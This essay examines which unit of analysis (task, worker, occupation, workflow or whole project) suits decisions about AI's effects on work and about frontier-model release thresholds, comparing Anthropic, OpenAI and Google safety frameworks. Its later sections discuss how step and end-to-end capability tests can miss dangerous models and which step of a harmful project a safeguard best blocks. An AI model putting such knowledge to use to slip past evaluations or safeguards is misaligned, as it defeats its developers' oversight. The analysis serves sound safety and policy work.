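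In its November share-offering documents, Anthropic first stated that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so either is enough. A company that measured a pace of 1.8 times today and expected 2.2 times from its next models would meet the threshold without having observed a doubling. Anthropic's statement therefore doesn't mean that its current models have doubled the pace of progress, and it doesn't contradict the August report, which described the pace at that time.

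Cotra reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but the policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. The baselines also differ, since METR compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI was already helping with research by 2025, that baseline is too fast, and a comparison with an earlier period might give more than 2. If the fastest sustained rate was well above the average for METR's baseline, a comparison with that rate might give less than 2.

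The best estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so more precise statistics would not settle whether Anthropic is above or below 2. Including expected progress makes this uncertainty less important, because the company can prepare before the evidence is clear. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, especially when the supporting data are confidential.

A threshold based on the pace of progress can at least detect acceleration before AI can fully replace researchers. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of such early acceleration in its February risk report. METR also thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were not detailed enough.

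## Which unit suits which decision

A company can reasonably tighten its safeguards because it expects AI research to accelerate, but a benefits office can't pay every worker whose job AI might change. Four tests help to match a unit to a decision:

1. Does the decision act on that unit? A college teaches skills, an employer reorganises workflows, and a benefits office pays people.
2. Which error costs more, acting without need or failing to act?
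3. How early does the measure move? Task ratings can change within weeks of a new model, while wages may take years.
4. Do the scores add up to the population concerned?

The cost of each error determines how sure someone needs to be before acting. If *F* is the cost of acting when there was no need, and *M* is the cost of failing to act when there was, acting is worthwhile when the chance of trouble is above

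*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If an unnecessary course costs $5,000 and a missed chance to retrain costs $20,000, the course is worth offering to anyone with more than a 20% chance of needing it. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the safeguard is worth adding whenever the chance of danger is more than 1%.

The choice of unit also depends on how harmful it is to miss a dangerous model compared with flagging a safe one. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous. A test of single steps flags all 10, along with 30 safe ones. An end-to-end test flags only 5 of the dangerous models but no safe ones.

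| | Step test | End-to-end test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 5 |
| Safe models flagged | 30 | 0 |
| Total cost if a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm | 30 | 10 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 times as much | 30 | 100 |

With these invented numbers, the step test is the better choice when a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm.

Totals are misleading when the unit scored differs from the population being counted. Exposed tasks can be added up to give hours of work, but not a number of workers. News reports made this kind of mistake when they read 11.7% of wage value as 11.7% of the workforce.

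The table applies the tests to six decisions.

| Decision | Main unit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Placing training funds | Tasks, weighted by hours and grouped by skill | Courses teach skills, and planners need warning before jobs change |
| Supporting workers' incomes | The individual worker's job and earnings | Payments go to people, and exposure doesn't show who has lost income |
| Choosing a career | The occupation, on several measures | People train for occupations, and no single measure is reliable over a career |
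| Deploying AI in a firm | The firm's own workflow | The firm pays for checking and corrections as well as for drafting |
| Releasing a model | The whole harmful project, with step tests as a warning | Severe harm takes a finished project, but waiting to see one is too risky |
| Guarding a harmful workflow | The step, scored by its effect on the whole | A safeguard acts on one step, but its purpose is to stop the project |

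### Winners and losers in the same occupation

An occupational average can mislead the people who run training or income support programmes for workers. Freund and Mann modelled what happens to pay when language models automate some of an occupation's tasks. They grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among them. Workers spend more than half their time on a single category in only 2% of occupations, so automating one category usually leaves most of the job in place.

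They then estimated workers' skill at different tasks from a US survey that has tracked the same people's jobs and wages since 1979. In their example, software engineers code, while economists code and write. A person's pay as a software engineer indicates their coding skill. Once that is known, their pay as an economist indicates their writing skill.

In the resulting projection, AI removes the advantage that brought office workers who specialise in processing information to the job, so they leave for work that pays less. Colleagues who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating people stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people from other occupations, who can now enter because the job no longer requires the skill they lacked.

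Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people now do the work. An invented office shows how this can happen:

| Group | Pay before | Pay after |
|---|---|---|
| Five records specialists, who leave | $50,000 | $42,000 |
| Five customer specialists, who stay | $46,000 | $52,000 |
| Five newcomers from other occupations | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| **Average in the occupation** | **$48,000** | **$51,000** |
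| **Average for the original ten workers** | **$48,000** | **$47,000** |

Someone who looked only at the occupation would see a 6% rise in pay, although half of the original workers lost $8,000 a year.

This wage result is a projection. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out what happens if cheaper office work lowers that price. It also relies on the 2023 benchmark for exposure and on the skills of a generation that was young in 1979. The direction of the result is more believable than any specific amount.

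Employment data also point to differences within occupations. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes payroll research that found employment fell by up to 13% among early- and mid-career workers in the occupations where AI could fully automate the most tasks. Another study, of job postings and hiring, attributes the fall in entry-level work mainly to remote working, which makes junior staff more expensive to train. The two explanations are hard to separate because the jobs people can do remotely are often the ones AI can do.

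A training fund can use exposed hours to decide which regions and courses to support, then ask applicants how they spend their own working week. In the invented office, a course in customer work would help the records specialists more than their colleagues. The fund must also decide how much weight to give tasks that depend on software that doesn't exist yet. It can tolerate some false alarms, because a useful skill still has value if the old job survives.

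The kind of task automated matters as well as the number of hours. According to research by Autor and Thompson, summarised in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, automating an occupation's expert tasks opens the job to more people but lowers its pay, while automating its simpler tasks raises pay but opens the job to fewer people. Workers in two equally exposed occupations could therefore need quite different help.

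Income support is easier to match to a unit, because it can be based on each worker's lost earnings. If a benefits office used exposure to decide who qualifies, it would pay people in exposed occupations whose earnings had risen and refuse people who had lost work in occupations with low exposure scores. Lost earnings can only be measured after the fact, but the delay does less harm here because support can be paid after a loss. Exposure is still useful for estimating next year's budget, as long as the estimate allows for exposed workers who keep their jobs.

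### Choosing a career with several measures

A student has to choose a career long before the effects of AI on it are known. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares six existing projections of exposure with a new one based on Claude and ChatGPT use. The existing projections measure different things, including the share of tasks AI could do, crowd workers' opinions about abilities, and the overlap between a job's tasks and the wording of AI patents.

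Because the projections differ considerably, the study averages five of them, including its own, and finds that healthcare practice offers the best combination of higher pay and lower exposure. Projections published since 2020 tend to give higher exposure scores to better-paid and more complex occupations, so a student who simply avoided exposure would often miss out on good pay.

Averaging is sensible when nobody knows which measure is best, but some of the seven projections overlap and may share errors. For example, Massenkoff and McCrory's projection relies partly on the 2023 benchmark, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent projections.

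The measures also need a common scale before a researcher averages them. Massenkoff and McCrory's scores have a standard deviation of 0.12, so a second set with a standard deviation of 0.24 would have about twice as much influence on the combined ranking. Converting both sets to ranks fixes this, but the result no longer describes a share of work.

A student should also look at the spread. An occupation that scores 40 on all five measures has the same average as one that scores 0, 0, 40, 80 and 80, but the second is a much riskier choice. The study's online tool lets people look up individual projections, which is more useful to a student than the average alone.

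### Testing a firm's own work

An employer is best placed to measure the right unit, because it can run its own workflow from start to finish and count the results it accepts. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With AI, the worker spends 10 minutes producing a draft and 25 minutes checking it, and one draft in ten is so poor that the worker has to start again by hand. The average time is then 10 + 25 + (0.1 × 60) = 41 minutes. AI has cut drafting time by 83%, but the total time per accepted report by only 32%.

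A pilot like this doesn't need to be large if most attempts succeed, and the firm can stop it if the results are bad. It should include both ordinary and awkward cases, since AI will look better than it is if staff choose only the easiest work. Task ratings are useful mainly for deciding which workflows to try first.

Results from other firms are a weaker guide. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* describes a study of nearly 22,000 firms, in which those that spent the most on AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over two years. These firms spent an average of $33 per employee per month, which seems far too little to explain that much growth, and growing firms may just buy more software.

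### What the thresholds for releasing a model count

AI developers usually base the decision on whether a model has reached a threshold in their company's safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mostly define these thresholds in large units.

| Developer | Area | Operative words | What the threshold counts |
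|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novel biological and chemical weapons | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | A whole project by a well-funded team |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High level | "create known biological or chemical threats" | A finished weapon made by a novice |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical level | "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | A complete attack |
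| Google | Biology and cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm across all likely attackers |
| Anthropic | AI research | "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | The work of a whole research staff |
| Google | AI research | "the work of any team of researchers at Google" | The work of a team |
| OpenAI | AI research, Critical level | "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" | The pace of progress |

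In Anthropic's wording, "agent" means a biological or chemical agent. Several of these thresholds can be met in more than one way. For instance, a model also reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

Even thresholds that use the same unit can differ widely. Anthropic's second condition for AI research is based on a doubled pace of progress, while OpenAI's threshold requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. A company whose models improved three times as fast as before could exceed Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's, although the two baselines also differ.

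Anthropic's unit of analysis has grown. The company reports that its 2024 evaluations of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 it made the ability to automate entry-level AI research a separate threshold, and its 2026 policy refers to the whole research staff. The smaller tests became less useful for deciding when stronger protection was needed as models passed them.

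A larger unit can also change which safeguard makes sense. Google expects faster AI research to come from models built into workflows rather than from a model alone. Someone who stole only the model would then gain less, which Google gives as a reason against the most expensive security for models that speed up research. It recommends stronger security for a model that could fully automate a team's work.

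Some of these units make sense only inside one company. A developer with ten researchers could automate its entire research staff much sooner than one with a thousand. The share of staff automated is therefore a problematic unit for shared rules such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers as guidance alongside the policies of twelve companies. A completed attack is a better unit for comparing developers because it means much the same at each of them.

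### Do the tests match the thresholds?

Capability tests match the risk thresholds they are meant to inform only loosely, and the match is weakest in biology. OpenAI's framework describes tests of whether a model can provide sensitive information at each of five stages of making a weapon, and whether it can work with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials. These tests cover individual steps, while the threshold refers to a novice who succeeds at the whole project.

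Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because nobody can run a trial in which volunteers design and release a new pathogen. The evidence has to come from single steps and harmless substitutes. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The comparison groups also differ somewhat. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a team using the new model with one that has, for example, only the AI available in 2023. OpenAI's threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Google's uses a baseline without generative AI. A trial that gives its control group today's internet measures something slightly different from all three.

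Google's unit is the furthest from anything a test can report. Expected harm is roughly

number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success

and an uplift trial informs only the middle term. Intelligence analysts may have some idea of the number of attempts, but the result will depend heavily on their judgement. The advantage of this unit is that it adds up to what society cares about, which a success rate alone doesn't.

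The match is better for cyber. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Less than four weeks later, the company stated in *Path to Astra* that the model met that level because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems.

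The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra cover parts of that claim. Irregular tested it on flaws in real software and hardware, though the model solved none of the hardest-level challenges. The AI Security Institute tested it on a complete intrusion, but into a single simulated network with no active defenders. Neither test alone matches "many hardened real-world critical systems", but together they make OpenAI's conclusion fairly convincing.

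Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training and evaluation. This makes sense if missing a critical capability would do far more harm than a false alarm. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

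### Step tests to rule danger out, finished projects to confirm it

The first advantage of step tests is speed. OpenAI runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every model its framework covers and keeps expensive "deep dives", such as laboratory studies, for when it needs more evidence. Few developers could do deep dives for each release. Even routine testing can be slow. Anthropic once missed its own three-month testing deadline by three days, and later extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

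Step scores also change while the number of finished projects is still zero. Google uses these early changes to set "alert thresholds" below the level it is worried about. If scores rise by about 10 points with each release, and a safeguard takes two releases to build, the threshold should be at least 20 points below that level. An end-to-end test that goes from no successes to many in one generation can't provide that warning.

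A low score on one step can be strong evidence that a model can't supply a whole weapons project. This holds if every route to the weapon requires that step and the model can neither do it nor help anyone else do it. A high score proves much less, because the model could still fail at other steps.

A single completed run in an end-to-end test shows that the whole project is possible under the test's conditions, regardless of the step scores, but a failed run shows little. This is particularly true when almost nobody finishes and the trial lacks the statistical power to detect an improvement.

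Models now pass most step tests, so developers have to rely on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. This strengthens the case for testing finished projects. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Developers need both automated tests and more expensive end-to-end tests. Under OpenAI's framework, the company's advisers may decide that no further action is necessary if a model's automated test scores stay below preset levels. If developers ran end-to-end tests only after high scores, they would not discover that the automated tests were missing dangerous models. They should therefore also run end-to-end tests on some low-scoring models. OpenAI's framework calls for periodic deeper studies to validate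 the automated tests, but it does not set a schedule for them.

### Which step to guard

Deciding where to put a safeguard is the only decision here that acts directly on a step. Neither the step that is hardest for an attacker nor the one where AI raises the success rate by the most percentage points is reliably the best one to guard.

Success rates multiply when every step has to succeed, and a safeguard that blocks an AI model's help at one step returns that step to its rate without AI. In this invented project, an attacker with AI finishes 4% of the time:

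| Step | Success without AI | Success with AI | Chance of finishing if a safeguard blocks AI help here |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Second | 10% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Third | 8% | 10% | 3.2% |

The second step is the best one to guard because AI makes success there five times as likely. Guarding the first step or the third, which is the hardest, has a smaller effect, and it is the same for both because AI multiplies the success rate by only 1.25 at each. That increase amounts to 16 percentage points at the first step and 2 at the third.

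The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no way around them. If another model can help with the second step, or a different method avoids it, the safeguard achieves much less. It may then be better to safeguard a step that every route shares, even if AI helps with it less. The developer also has to consider legitimate users, because blocking a step that thousands of researchers do every day disrupts more legitimate work than blocking one that hardly anyone has a good reason to attempt.

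When money is the main obstacle to an attack, the costs of its phases add up instead of multiplying, so the best phase to guard is the one where AI saves the attacker the most money.

### Reporting several units together

If different decisions need different units, researchers could publish estimates for several units instead of debating which one to use. Lee (2026), in *Position*, makes the fullest proposal of this kind for forecasts of AI's effects on work. Lee describes a "unit-of-analysis mismatch": many measures score occupations, while AI acts on tasks and workflows, and firms reorganise whole teams. Adding up task scores can then overstate displacement in some jobs and understate reorganisation in others.

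Lee recommends separate forecasts for what AI can do, whether people adopt it, how workflows change, and what happens to employment and pay. This is the most useful part of the proposal because a forecaster who gets capability right but adoption wrong would learn which part to correct. With a single exposure score, the forecaster couldn't tell which part was wrong.

The paper also calls for benchmarks of whole workflows and of teams, with specialists in each occupation deciding what counts as acceptable work. Results would include quality, types of error, cost and the human oversight needed, as well as the completion rate. Employers could use these results directly, because two systems that both finish 80% of cases are not equally useful if one's mistakes are obvious and the other's take an hour to find.

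Lee's suggestion of "ensemble measurement" needs more care. It combines imperfect indicators, such as surveys, job advertisements and usage records, into one measure of AI use. This works if the indicators measure roughly the same thing, but otherwise it can hide an important disagreement. The five measures of AI use that Yin and Ogut compared with employment projections gave results between −1.50 and +1.74 percentage points. Their average is about +0.17, which suggests almost no relationship, although two of the measures pointed strongly one way and three the other.

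Someone also has to test which units produce accurate forecasts. Lee proposes public forecasting competitions with shared data and rules, scored with methods such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an occupation will shrink and it doesn't, the score is 0.81, while a 60% forecast would score 0.36. Comparing scores over many occupations would show whether forecasts based on tasks are more accurate than those based on workflows or recorded use.

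Lee notes that a forecast about clerical work may take several years to evaluate and that official statistics change as more data come in. By then, the AI systems behind the forecast will be long out of date. Short-term forecasts of adoption and time savings would give faster feedback, but a method that predicts these well may not predict employment well.

Publishing more numbers also makes it easier to quote them selectively. A company could advertise the share of steps completed, while a critic could quote the share of projects finished from the same report. Researchers can limit this by naming the main unit and the decision it is meant to inform before they see the results.
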